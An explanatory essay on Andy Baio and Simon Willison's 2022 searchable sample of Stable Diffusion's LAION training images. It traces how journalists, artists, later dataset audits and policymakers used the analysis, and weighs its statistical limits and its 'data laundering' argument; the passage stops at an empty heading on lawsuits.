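# How Andy Baio's analysis of Stable Diffusion's training images was used by journalists, artists and courts

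## What Baio and Willison published in 2022

In August 2022 Andy Baio and Simon Willison published a searchable online database of about 12 million images from the training data of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI, the company that backed the model, had released it to the public for free a week earlier. Baio writes in *About Me* that his career includes the blog Waxy.org, which he has written since 2002, a period as Kickstarter's first chief technology officer, and the XOXO festival for independent artists. Willison created Datasette, an open-source tool for publishing databases on the web.

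Willison (2022) wrote in *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images* that he built the database and the search tool, and that Baio analysed the contents and wrote them up on Waxy.org in an essay of the same title. Baio also published two related essays, "Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art" a few days before and "AI Data Laundering" at the end of September.

### How LAION assembled the training data

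Stable Diffusion was trained on images paired with captions. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled the pairs. The team started from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of around three billion web pages roughly every month. They extracted every image tag with alt text, the short description that a page's author can attach to an image for screen readers and search engines, and used that text as the caption. Their software downloaded each image and discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. It ran the rest through CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar numbers. For every pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two embeddings,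 which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. They discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This test removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion.

The resulting list, LAION-5B, contains addresses and captions but no images. Its 2.32 billion pairs with English captions form a subset called LAION-2B-en.

LAION then sorted the English pairs by predicted visual appeal. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a linear model that used an image's CLIP embedding to predict how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. The model learned from ratings of AI-generated images, logos, and about 250,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com. About 600 million images scored 5 or more, of which 12 million scored 6 or more.

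The developers, a team led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, used these sets in stages. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, their research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, they trained the first version at low resolution on LAION-2B-en and then on 170 million large images. They trained three later versions on images that scored above 5. For two of those versions, the card also lists a minimum image size of 512 by 512 pixels and a limit on the estimated probability of a watermark.

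All this was public, which made Stable Diffusion far more open than OpenAI's rival DALL-E 2, whose training data stayed private. But artists still had no practical way to find out whether their work was included. The lists ran to hundreds of millions of rows, in file formats that few people outside data engineering open. LAION ran a search page, but it compared embeddings, which represent images and text as numbers, and returned images whose numbers were close to the query's. Visitors could not search for captions containing a given name or count them.

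### The dataset browser

Baio and Willison considered loading all 600 million images, but hosting them would have cost too much, so they used the 12 million with a score of 6 or more. *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* (Willison, 2022) documents the work command by command. The subset came as seven files of 325 megabytes each. Willison loaded them into one database table of 12,096,835 rows, each with an image's address, caption, dimensions and score, and built a full-text index of the captions. A search then took about 20 milliseconds. A short function extracted the hostname from each address, and the database counted the rows for each hostname.

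Baio listed over 1,800 artists, nearly 2,000 celebrities and 600 fictional characters. A query searched the captions for each name as an exact phrase and stored the number of matches. The finished database was just under four gigabytes and ran at first on a server that cost $1.87 a month. The database stayed online until December 2023.

Baio found that about 47% of the images came from only 100 domains. These are some of the domain counts:

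| Site | Images | Share of the 12.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | over 1 million | 8.5% |
| WordPress-hosted blogs | 819,000 | 6.8% |
| Fine Art America (prints and posters) | 698,000 | 5.8% |
| 123RF (stock images) | 497,000 | 4.1% |
| Flickr | 121,000 | 1.0% |
| DeviantArt | 67,000 | 0.6% |
| iStockPhoto | 23,000 | 0.2% |
| Getty Images | 15,000 | 0.1% |
| ArtStation | 6,292 | 0.05% |

Willison's own post lists 601,106 images for Fine Art America, almost 100,000 fewer than Baio's count. This is probably because Willison's function treated every hostname as a separate site, while Baio added up the hostnames that belonged to the same site.

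Thomas Kinkade was the artist named most often, in 9,268 captions. Only three of the top 25 artists were still alive. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name was one of the most popular terms in image generator prompts, appeared in 15 captions, and the illustrator James Gurney in 73. Donald Trump was the celebrity named most often, in nearly 11,000 captions. Several internet stars, including MrBeast, did not appear at all, and Baio asked readers to help explain why. The superheroine Captain Marvel appeared in 4,993 captions and Mickey Mouse in 520.

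### What the counts can support

Baio wrote that the sample of 12 million images was about 2% of the 600 million used to train the later versions and 0.5% of the 2.3 billion used to train the first, and he repeated the warning in the passage on artists. He also called it "a representative sample", though one that skews towards more attractive pictures. Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Because the sample was the top-scoring 2% rather than a random 2%, its counts can't simply be multiplied by fifty to estimate totals for the 600 million.

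Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the scoring model in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* and found that the mix of sources changes with the score. The 25 most common domains supplied about 36% of images scoring at least 4.5 and about 52% of those scoring at least 6.5. The newcomers to the top 25 at the higher threshold were mostly sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and Redbubble. Baio's cut-off of 6 lies between the two, so his sample probably overstates both the concentration of sources and the share of images from art sites. Stock agencies such as Getty Images were among the leading sources in the wider set, so multiplying the 15,000 Getty images in his sample by fifty would give a poor estimate of Getty's presence there, and quite possibly a low one.

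The ranking of artists has the same problem. When Taylor and colleagues ran the scoring model on some 81,000 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits scored highest. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher, and only six of 107 works by Andy Warhol did. Kinkade painted glowing cottages and gardens, so a sample chosen by this score would strongly favor him, and he may not rank first in the full data.

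*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, puts the training set at 160 million images rather than 600 million. The difference may be due to the size and watermark filters listed on the model card, which would have removed many images with high enough aesthetic scores. If so, the filters would also have removed some of the 12 million images Baio analyzed.

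An image could also be on the training list without being used. The model card gives 237,000 training steps on LAION-2B-en, with 2,048 images per step. If the batch size stayed the same throughout, that makes about 485 million images, roughly a fifth of the 2.3 billion listed, so most of them cannot have been used in the first stage. The images in the browser are more likely to have been used, because the next version trained for 515,000 steps on high-scoring images alone. At the same batch size, that is over a billion images, enough to go through even a set of 600 million at least once.

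Baio noted that counting images by domain does not always show where they came from. Besides the 6,292 images on ArtStation's own domain, he found 2,740 on other sites, such as Pinterest, with "artstation" in the caption. Users saved most of Pinterest's million images from elsewhere, so that count shows little about whose work they are. Baio did not mention that the counts are of rows, and that the same picture can fill several. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B.

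Names in captions are even looser evidence. Baio warned that a search for "Pink" or "Prince" returns many images unrelated to the singers and, after a reader's comment, noted that Stan Lee wrote comics but did not draw them. Full names can also mislead. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) checked images whose captions named a particular person or art style and found that, on average, only 60% showed what the caption named. A search for a painter's full name also misses paintings whose captions omit the painter or give only a surname, and these errors are harder to measure.

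A caption count cannot measure how much an artist's work affected the model. Rutkowski is the obvious example. Baio remarked that some names popular in prompts were rarer in the data than one would expect, but he did not pursue the point. The text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, may partly explain why these names were popular despite being rare. Stable Diffusion took its encoder from CLIP and kept it fixed, and OpenAI had trained CLIP on its own 400 million image-text pairs, which nobody outside the company can search. The name "Greg Rutkowski" could therefore have carried associations before the model processed any LAION images.

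The 15 captions also don't rule out that the model learned Rutkowski's style from LAION. Fifteen is far below the 200 to 600 images that Verma and colleagues estimate Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate a face or style, but their estimate is for the whole training set, and Baio's 15 comes from half a percent of it.

### Baio's two arguments

"Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art" begins with Baio enjoying his new access to DALL-E 2, which he was using to make pictures of slugs getting married. He then writes, "I've never felt so conflicted using an emerging technology". He asks whether it is ethical to train a model on copyrighted work without permission or credit, to let people generate pictures in a living artist's style without paying the artist, and to charge for the service. He thought training might be fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence,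 but that only a judge could decide. He expected the matter to end up in court, and it soon did.

He more firmly rejects as absurd the defence that a model learns as a human artist does, by looking at other people's work. His main reason is scale, since no painter produces thousands of pictures a minute. He also says that models are "memorizing the features" of their training images, which is easy to misread as a claim that they store the whole training set. According to the model card, the model shows some memorization of images that occur repeatedly in the data, and *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* recovered near-copies of some training images by deliberately targeting duplicates. Neither finding supports that reading, and Baio's objection does not depend on it.

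Stability AI comes off worse than OpenAI in the essay. OpenAI had at least tried to filter out sexual and violent material and to block celebrities. Stable Diffusion shipped with a safety filter that users could easily switch off, and its licence let commercial services such as NightCafe offer customers a menu of living artists' names, including Simon Stålenhag, who had objected. Baio asks companies for an opt-out from future training and for ways to help the artists who choose to take part. He does not ask anyone to withdraw the tools, and he allows that the risks "may be overblown". (An essay that autumn about the illustrator Hollie Mengert took up the case of one artist whose style a stranger had copied.)

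The August essay already uses the phrase "laundering human creativity", which "AI Data Laundering" develops into an argument about institutions. Baio wrote the later piece in response to Make-A-Video, a video generator that Meta had announced the day before. Meta had trained it partly on WebVid-10M, a public dataset of 10.7 million clips. Willison (2022), in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*, had made that dataset searchable and traced the clips to the stock agency Shutterstock.

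Baio describes an arrangement in which a university or nonprofit gathers the data, and sometimes trains the model too, with some funding from a company that stands to benefit. The company then builds the result into a product. He argues that a copyright claim against the gathering and training is harder to win because they happen in a non-commercial setting, and American courts weigh the purpose of a use when deciding whether it is fair. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022) highlighted the central passage, in which Baio writes that the arrangement "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability".

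The factual part holds up well for Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann and colleagues name Stability AI and the AI company Hugging Face as sponsors of LAION-5B. They state that nobody notified the people whose data it contains, and they strongly advise against using it in finished products. By then, Stability AI had put a model trained on it into DreamStudio, its commercial service. Meta is a less clear example, because its other source was 10 million clips that Microsoft's research arm had collected from YouTube, and Microsoft is neither a university nor a nonprofit.

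The legal step is weaker, and Baio himself said it was unclear whether training on copyrighted work infringes at all. Courts also judge fair use separately for each use, so a nonprofit's good standing would not automatically protect a company that sells what the nonprofit made. Sponsorship does not prove that anyone set out to avoid liability. LAION said its purpose was to give outside researchers the kind of data that a few large laboratories kept to themselves, and Baio could analyze the images only because LAION had made its data public.

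Baio's precedent was MegaFace, a set of several million photographs of faces that researchers at the University of Washington took from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They built it for research, and companies later used it to develop facial recognition. It harmed people's privacy more than their copyright, so the case has little bearing on fair use. It is more relevant to accountability, because the university later withdrew MegaFace but could not recall the copies that others had already downloaded.

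## Use by journalists and in artists' campaigns

In the days after Baio and Willison published the browser, American newspapers were reporting that many artists objected to Jason Allen winning an art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Willison reports that The New York Times and The Washington Post both mentioned the analysis in their stories about the prize, and that both stories were on the papers' website front pages on the same day.

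This was probably the largest audience the analysis ever had, but it was only loosely connected to the story. Midjourney is a separate product from Stable Diffusion, and its maker had not published its training data, so nobody could use the browser to find out which pictures had contributed to the winning entry. At most, the browser gave reporters an example of where such a system gets its images. The two front pages are also better evidence of the analysis's reach than of its influence, because a mention is weak evidence that an article relied on it.

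Willison also lists an article in the German magazine Der Spiegel, whose headline means "This software turns you into an AI artist", and says it quoted a translated snippet from his blog. *Article in Spiegel Netzwelt* (2022), posted by the Munich Center for Machine Learning on 31 August, describes the article as coverage of Stable Diffusion, which the research group of the center's member Björn Ommer had helped to develop. The snippet may well come from *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), a general introduction to the model that Willison had posted two days earlier and that soon ranked among Google's top ten results for the model's name. If so, Der Spiegel quoted him as a commentator on the model, and the article hardly counts as a use of the dataset analysis.

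### Figures, a search tool and an expert to call

Specialist outlets repeated much more of the analysis. 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion's AI*, written for people who make games and digital art, covers the leading websites, artists, celebrities and fictional characters, and invites readers to try the browser. It also repeats a finding about pornography, that only 222 of the 12 million images, about 0.002%, got the highest possible score from a program that estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe.

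80 Level copied the figures correctly and gave both totals, 2.3 billion training images and 12 million examined, but left out Baio's warning that his sample was only a small part of the whole. Readers could therefore easily take its statement that almost half of the images came from 100 domains as a finding about all 2.3 billion. The technology blog Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2022) reprinted the warning in full, including both percentages. The Japanese online magazine Gigazine put both totals in its headline.

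The sample's skew towards attractive pictures was a bigger weakness than its size, so omitting the warning about size did less harm than one might expect. Readers would not have learned about the skew from that warning. 80 Level did include a more useful one, that selecting for beauty may have removed a lot of pornography from the sample.

Other writers focused more on the browser than on the counts. The German newsletter Good Internet introduced it as "A Data-Explorer for Stable Diffusion" in *Stable Diffusion is creative Napalm and I love it*, alongside a Wired article containing interviews with artists whose work was in the training data. The newsletter repeated the warning about sample size and noted that the makers of Stable Diffusion had disclosed their data sources while OpenAI had not. Traffic to the browser strained its first server, which had 256 megabytes of memory, and Willison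 moved it to one with four gigabytes. The browser went offline in December 2023, so readers who follow the links in these articles can no longer use it to check the figures.

Reporters also began to consult Baio directly. In September 2022 MIT Technology Review interviewed the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski and cited Baio on how LAION had filtered its data. The article said that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B. The developers are more specific in the model card, where they list English-language subsets. In November The Verge published a long article on copyright and fair use in AI. Baio linked to it on his blog, Waxy, in *Movetodon, find your Twitter friends on Mastodon*, and mentioned that he had talked to the reporter.

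### The Hollie Mengert case

That same month Baio published *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) on Waxy, for which he interviewed both sides in a dispute over a model that imitated one living illustrator.

The model's maker had used DreamBooth, a technique that Google announced on 26 August 2022. DreamBooth is a form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of images. The user supplies as few as three to five pictures and a label. The model comes to associate the label with the person, object or style in the pictures, and the user can then put the label into a prompt. Google kept its code private because malicious users might create misleading images. Eleven days after the announcement, an engineer at Amazon Web Services released a version for Stable Diffusion. Baio tried the technique on 30 photographs of himself, which took about 20 minutes and cost about 40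 cents.

DreamBooth made the contents of the original training data matter less. Until then, Stable Diffusion could imitate only people and styles that appeared often in its training data. It drew a good Mickey Mouse but a poor Danny DeVito, and it could not produce a likeness of Baio. The browser gave artists at least a rough idea of whether they were in the data. With DreamBooth's fine-tuning, a stranger could imitate an artist who was not in it. The opt-out from future training that Baio had asked companies for in August would not have prevented that.

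Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian mechanical engineering student in New Brunswick, Canada, wanted to make comic books and was looking for a way to get a consistent two-dimensional style from Stable Diffusion. He did not know the work of Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, until he helped another Reddit user who was trying to train a model on her pictures and getting poor results. Kalu improved the selection of pictures, settled on 32 illustrations and trained the model for about 2.5 hours on a rented graphics processor for less than $2. He released it under an open licence, and users typed "holliemengert artstyle" into their prompts to get the style. The most popular comment on his Reddit announcement asked how he thought the artist felt, now that thousands of people could copy her.

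Mengert told Baio that it felt invasive and that she would have said no if Kalu had asked. She could not have given permission for many of the pictures, because she had made them for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, who owned them. The use of her name bothered her most, and she did not think the model's pictures were even in her style. The model could mimic brush textures and pick up some colors and shapes, but she considered those the most superficial part of illustration and did not think they were what got her hired. She prided herself on expressive, relatable characters and did not see herself in the ones the model produced. She suspected that the model's maker had thought of her as "more of a brand or something" than as a person.

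Kalu believed that training and using the model were legal, that courts would probably find them to be fair use, and that nobody can copyright a style. He pointed out that Stable Diffusion does not store its training images, since over 100 terabytes of them went into a model of only four gigabytes. He also thought the technology was inevitable, with Adobe and Microsoft already adding it to their products. On Reddit he had written that anyone who used Stable Diffusion was contributing to "the destruction of the current industry", and that people who drew a moral line at fine-tuning on a single artist were deceiving themselves.

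Kalu's argument from file size works for the original model but not for his own. At the resolution Baio used for his photographs, 32 uncompressed pictures take up about 25 megabytes, which easily fits in a four-gigabyte model. Kalu's model may not have memorized any of them, but its size is no evidence either way. The rule about style does not settle the legal question either, because Kalu had also copied 32 particular pictures to train on them. In the comments under the essay, one reader objected more broadly that nobody could build a model without the pictures, whether or not it stores them. Another replied that human artists learn from other people's pictures too.

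Kalu hesitated once, when Baio asked whether an artist who disliked the result should have any say. He said this case was "rather different" because it used artists' own work to replace them, but he concluded that, legally, artists would not really have a say if the model was transformative.

The next day Kalu wrote to ask how the conversation with Mengert had gone, and Baio told him that she was unhappy. Kalu called that "fair enough". He said he had used her name because he did not want to hide whose work he had trained the model on, and that he could not change this now. Two minutes later he renamed the model from "hollie-mengert-artstyle" to "Illustration-Diffusion" and added a line saying that Mengert was not affiliated with it. The new name associated her less closely with the model, but she still had not consented to it, and people who found it were now less likely to realize that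 it was trained on her pictures. Two days later Kalu released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

Several blogs covered the story within its first weeks. Boing Boing credited Baio and quoted Mengert and Kalu at length. FlowingData, a blog about statistics and charts, quoted only Mengert. Both brought Baio's account to more readers, but neither added reporting that confirmed it. Boing Boing's quotation describes Kalu as an engineer in Halifax, which differs from the current essay, probably because Baio corrected it after Boing Boing copied the passage. A member of an illustrators' forum recommended the article and the discussion beneath it.

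Rukavina recounts in *The Frightening Essence of our AI-Distilled Selves* that he read Baio's essay on the day it appeared, followed the same video tutorial as Baio and trained a model on 18 photographs of himself. An hour later, the model was producing portraits.

The following year, after Rutkowski and other artists had asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models, someone built a model specifically to imitate him, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*. His case closely resembles Mengert's and confirms that removing work from the original data offers limited protection, but the resemblance does not show that Baio's essay influenced how anyone saw Rutkowski's case.

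### The phrase "data laundering"

In the documented cases, the phrase "data laundering" spread mostly through people quoting or linking to Baio's essay. The weblog werd.io quoted the sentence in which Baio defines the phrase, in a post also titled *AI Data Laundering*. The essay reached people in the film business through pixelsham, a link blog about computer animation and production technology, which repeated Baio's title and his passages on the Shutterstock clips in Meta's training data. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, passed on the argument without the phrase. The passage it chose includes Baio's admission that the law on training was unclear, so its readers got a more cautious version than the essay's title suggests.

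Longer works also cite the essay. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason lists it among his references on image generation, along with the analysis of the 12 million images, *Invasive Diffusion* and a fourth piece by Baio about online art communities that banned AI images. At least one academic paper, published in the ACM Digital Library in 2025, cites the essay.

When people used the phrase without credit, it is much harder to tell whether it came from Baio. People already used "data laundering" to mean disguising the origin of stolen or illegally collected data, and the metaphor is easy to apply to AI. Someone who applied it that way in 2023 may have got it from Baio, from a person who had read Baio, or from neither.

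LAION's founders give a very different account. *LAION Roars*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that volunteers assembled the dataset for roughly $10,000. Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher who helped found LAION, again said the aim was wider access to data when he spoke to Bloomberg. He was not answering Baio, but his account makes it harder to see LAION as a front that a company set up to avoid liability.

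It does less to answer the complaint about accountability. A group of volunteers with $10,000 can't compensate millions of artists, and a company that trains on the volunteers' list can still say that somebody else collected it. Baio's argument depends only on that result, whether or not anyone at LAION intended it.

Defenders of open datasets have a stronger reply, which is that outsiders can inspect the data. Their best example is the browser, which let artists search part of Stable Diffusion's training data, whereas they could search none of DALL-E 2's. If every company gathered its images in secret, there would be no laundering in Baio's sense, but artists would know even less about what had happened to their work. Still, Mengert's complaint was that nobody had asked beforehand, and letting artists look up their pictures afterward is a poor substitute for asking.

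### Artists in Washington

American artists took the same complaint to Congress. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists working in entertainment, raised money online to pay for lobbying. The association's *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies* describes a two-day visit to Washington, ending with an event in a House of Representatives office building. The artists Karla Ortiz, Matthew Cunningham and Steven Zapata showed their work there and explained what generative AI meant for their profession. The audience of about 80 included members of Congress, their staff and others concerned with intellectual property.

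Ortiz, who was by then also suing Stability AI, testified before the Senate's subcommittee on intellectual property in July 2023. Ortiz (2023) told the senators in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* that AI companies use artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation". Baio had raised the same three issues in August 2022, but Ortiz was describing what had happened to her own work and why she feared for her job, so the overlap is not evidence that she took the argument from him.

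Ortiz also took a firmer position than Baio, who had mixed feelings about the tools. She called the companies' practices "a dire threat to many American jobs" and put the blame directly on the companies that train the models, whereas the data laundering argument is about intermediaries.

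## Later tools and studies that examined training data

On 29 September 2022, Willison published the dataset browser's most direct successor, a browser for the WebVid-10M clips that Meta had used to train Make-A-Video. He described it as similar to the system he and Baio had made a few weeks earlier.

Max Bain and colleagues at Oxford had compiled WebVid and published it as a table with a web address and a short description for each clip. They wrote in their paper that they had scraped "the web". Willison loaded the table into a database and found that all 10,727,582 addresses began with the same Shutterstock prefix. As far as he could tell, the clips were the watermarked previews that Shutterstock shows for free.

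The domain count is much stronger evidence of where the clips came from than it was for images, because these addresses led to Shutterstock's own catalog, while Pinterest's million pictures had come from all over the web. Willison also counted every row, so his count had no sampling error.

The finding fit Baio's argument in "AI Data Laundering" because Bain and colleagues had justified their collection under a British copyright exception for non-commercial research and private study, and a large company then trained a model on the result. The news site The Decoder reported on the work within days. An update to its article *Meta's "Make-a-Video" turns texts into short videos* (2022) credits Willison with the Shutterstock finding and Baio with tracing Meta's other clips to YouTube. Willison later wrote about a music dataset from Google and about RedPajama, a large collection of text for training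 language models.

### Searching by caption and by picture

Have I Been Trained is a search site for artists made by Spawning, a group founded by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. DesignTAXI's *New Website Tells You If Your Images Have Been Fed To Art-Generating AI* covered its launch on 20 September 2022, three weeks after Baio's analysis. The site resembles the browser but has a different origin. Spawning says it built the site on search tools from the LAION community, whose own search page worked in the same way and was online before the browser.

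These tools use embedding search. The operator runs CLIP on every image in advance and stores the embeddings in an index. When a visitor submits a picture or words, the software compares their embedding with those in the index. LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) announced a new index for LAION-5B, built with a different version of CLIP.

Suppose a painter wants to know whether LAION-5B contains a certain harbor scene. A print shop has put the painting on its website with the caption "Boats at dusk, framed canvas". (LAION-5B includes only images that have captions.) Searching captions for the painter's name would miss it. Searching for "boats at dusk" would find it, but the painter would have to guess the shop's wording. With embedding search, the painter could upload a photograph of the painting, and the shop's copy should appear near the top of the results, whatever its caption.

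Embedding search has other weaknesses. It returns the closest images even when none of them is the right one, so a painter of harbors whose work is absent will see other people's harbor paintings and has to compare them by eye. Searching for a little-known painter's name is also unreliable because CLIP may have learned nothing about that name, whereas caption search would find every caption that contains it. And because similarity falls off gradually, there is no obvious cutoff for counting an artist's images, so embedding search could not easily have produced Baio's ranking of artists.

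In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery* (2023), Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues at the University of Maryland used similarity search to find out whether image generators copy their training data. They searched the same 12-million-image subset that Baio and Willison had used, but LAION offered that subset to everyone, so the shared choice is not evidence that Baio and Willison influenced the study. *Image Generators Copy Training Data* explains that comparing whole embeddings picks up overall likeness but can overlook a small matching area, such as a painting on the wall of a furnished room. Somepalli and colleagues therefore split the embeddings into pieces and compared the pieces.

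The two methods work well together. Vespa's *Billion Scale Image Search*, a sample application from a maker of search software, offers both for LAION-5B.

Have I Been Trained also lets artists flag their work for removal, roughly the opt-out Baio had asked for. According to HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says*, Spawning announced that its campaign had led to 78 million opt-outs. That total is a poor measure of how many artists looked themselves up, because Spawning also accepts opt-outs for entire websites.

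The protection is also narrow, because an opt-out applies to one address, not to a picture wherever it appears, as Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains. If five websites show the harbor scene, the painter has to register five addresses. LAION's table doesn't record the page on which an image appeared, which makes the image's owner harder to find.

### Audits before and after Baio's

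Before Baio and Willison's analysis, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) had audited LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, in *Multimodal datasets*. They found pornography, racist slurs, demeaning stereotypes, and images and captions depicting rape. Baio and Willison instead counted the websites and artists in the data, and gave the public a way to check the data.

*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) examined hateful language in the captions of LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. Its review of earlier audits lists the analysis of image addresses as one of their methods but cites no source for it, so this can't be counted as a reference to Baio. The review also places the 700 million duplicates in LAION-2B-en alone, where they make up nearly 30% of the pairs. If that is right, row counts in the English data are an even less reliable guide to the number of different pictures than if the duplicates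 were spread over all of LAION-5B.

The later audit closest to Baio's came out in 2024. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, counted websites across the whole of LAION-5B for the research project Knowing Machines. Their figures give a direct check on how far Baio's sample differs from the full list:

| Site | Share of the browser's 12.1 million images | Share of LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
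| Pinterest | 8.5% | about 2.5% |
| Shopify | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Applying Baio's Pinterest percentage to LAION-5B gives an estimate of about 500 million images, but Buschek and Thorp found nearly 155 million. The same calculation for Shopify, which hosts online shops, gives a slightly low estimate, so no single correction would fix both. Part of the difference may come from language, since Baio's sample had only English captions, and part from the sample's selection for beauty. That selection could also explain why Baio did not mention SlidePlayer, a PowerPoint-sharing site that supplied 72 million image-text pairs.

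Buschek and Thorp also explain why these sites rank so high. They estimate that under 40% of images on the web have alt text. SlidePlayer seems to add it automatically from the text on the slides, and Shopify's sellers write it for search engines. A domain's high count therefore partly reflects how the site handles captions. The dataset's contents also depended on LAION's cut-off for CLIP similarity. Raising it by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs, 16% of the total.

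They name neither Baio nor Willison. They describe the 600 million images scoring 5 or more as the smallest aesthetic subset, which overlooks the 12 million in the browser. Their work appears to be independent of Baio's analysis.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image-text pairs, for personal information and examined how privacy law would apply to it. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's résumés. CommonPool's makers supplied software that blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it missed at least 100 million real faces.

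One example from Hong and colleagues resembles the accountability problem Baio described. Someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of LAION's authors answered that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, because LAION was "not hosting any of these images". Baio had complained that a company could pass responsibility to a nonprofit, and here the nonprofit passed it on to a website. However, Hong and colleagues reached the problem through privacy law, so the resemblance does not show that their audit drew on his essay.

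### The Stanford study and the end of the browser

The audit with the largest practical effect was Thiel's (2023) search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material, conducted at the Stanford Internet Observatory and reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material. Some fingerprints match only exact copies, while others, made with Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still match after small changes to an image. He found further candidates with embedding search and automatic classifiers, and outside organizations verified many of them. Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected cases, and 404 Media reported that outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

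Fortune (2023) reports that Thiel began the study in September 2023, after another researcher had seen worrying keywords in image descriptions. An article archived by the AI Incident Database identifies that researcher as Alex Champandard, who had come across a caption in the copy of LAION-5B on Hugging Face. Champandard also noticed that somebody had reported a similar entry there in August 2022 and that a LAION engineer had not answered until March 2023. The browser also let people read captions, but it was not the source of Champandard's tip.

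On 19 December 2023, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily withdrawing its datasets "in an abundance of caution". It also urged people with copies of LAION-5B to delete them or remove the suspect links.

The dataset browser closed at almost the same time. Willison wrote in a notice dated 20 December that the search tool was no longer available. The description of its code, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *laion-aesthetic-datasette*, contains the same statement, and the code was last changed that day. Neither the notice nor the description gives a reason. The closure may well be connected to LAION's withdrawal a day earlier, but the date alone does not establish that. Willison had planned since 2022 to cut back the server once interest faded, so cost is another possible explanation.

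LAION spent eight months on its revision. Three groups of experts, including Thiel, gave it lists of fingerprints, which it compared with those it already had for the images in LAION-5B, so it could remove entries without opening any suspect links. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion pairs (LAION, 2024). It had removed 2,236 links that matched the lists, as well as links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

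LAION treats 2,236 as an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. That is reasonable for material on the lists, but the lists don't include abuse images that nobody has identified yet. LAION also complained that it had learned of the study from the press a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. LAION asked laboratories to switch to the new version, and researchers must now state their affiliation and accept conditions to get it. The removals dealt with abuse and privacy, so they didn't help artists who objected to the use of their work.

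LAION has continued to publish data, and its *News & releases* lists links to 12 million YouTube samples and a video dataset of 13 million hours. However, its public search page for LAION-5B was no longer accessible when Hong and colleagues wrote in 2025. People could still run the search software on their own computers, but that takes far more technical skill than typing a name into a website.

### Does openness only invite trouble?

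WebVid's later history supports the complaint that openness gets punished. In Ecosyste.ms' *WebVid Dataset*, a copy of the project's description, Bain reports that Shutterstock sent a cease-and-desist request and that he has been unable to provide even the list of addresses since 23 February 2024. He does not say what prompted the request, which came to light about 17 months after Willison's browser, so it would be rash to blame the browser. The withdrawal made Willison's finding harder to check but did not undo any training that companies had already done.

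LAION had a similar experience on a larger scale, because critics, auditors and litigants could all use what they found in the data it published. OpenAI avoided that kind of scrutiny by keeping its data private. A company comparing the two might reasonably decide not to publish its own data. Taylor and colleagues write that developers have become cautious about disclosing training data, and that it is now hard to tell how far current image generators rely on LAION.

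Baio and the other auditors did not necessarily cause the secrecy. OpenAI had withheld its data before Baio published anything, and companies also have commercial reasons to hide how they build their products. The people who inspected LAION's data mostly wanted more openness. Buschek and Thorp, who harshly criticize LAION for leaving known problems to others, credit its decision to publish with making their investigation possible. Outsiders also found errors in LAION's open data and helped correct them in its 2024 revision, although the illegal links had by then circulated for well over a year.

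If disclosure stays voluntary, though, the most open developers will keep taking most of the criticism. The law can change that by requiring everyone to disclose. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for these summaries, published in July 2025, includes a section for the websites that supplied the most scraped material. That would give outsiders something like Baio's list of domains, but a painter still could not look up a name or a picture, because the summaries would not include captions or image addresses.

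## Use in the lawsuits against Stability AI

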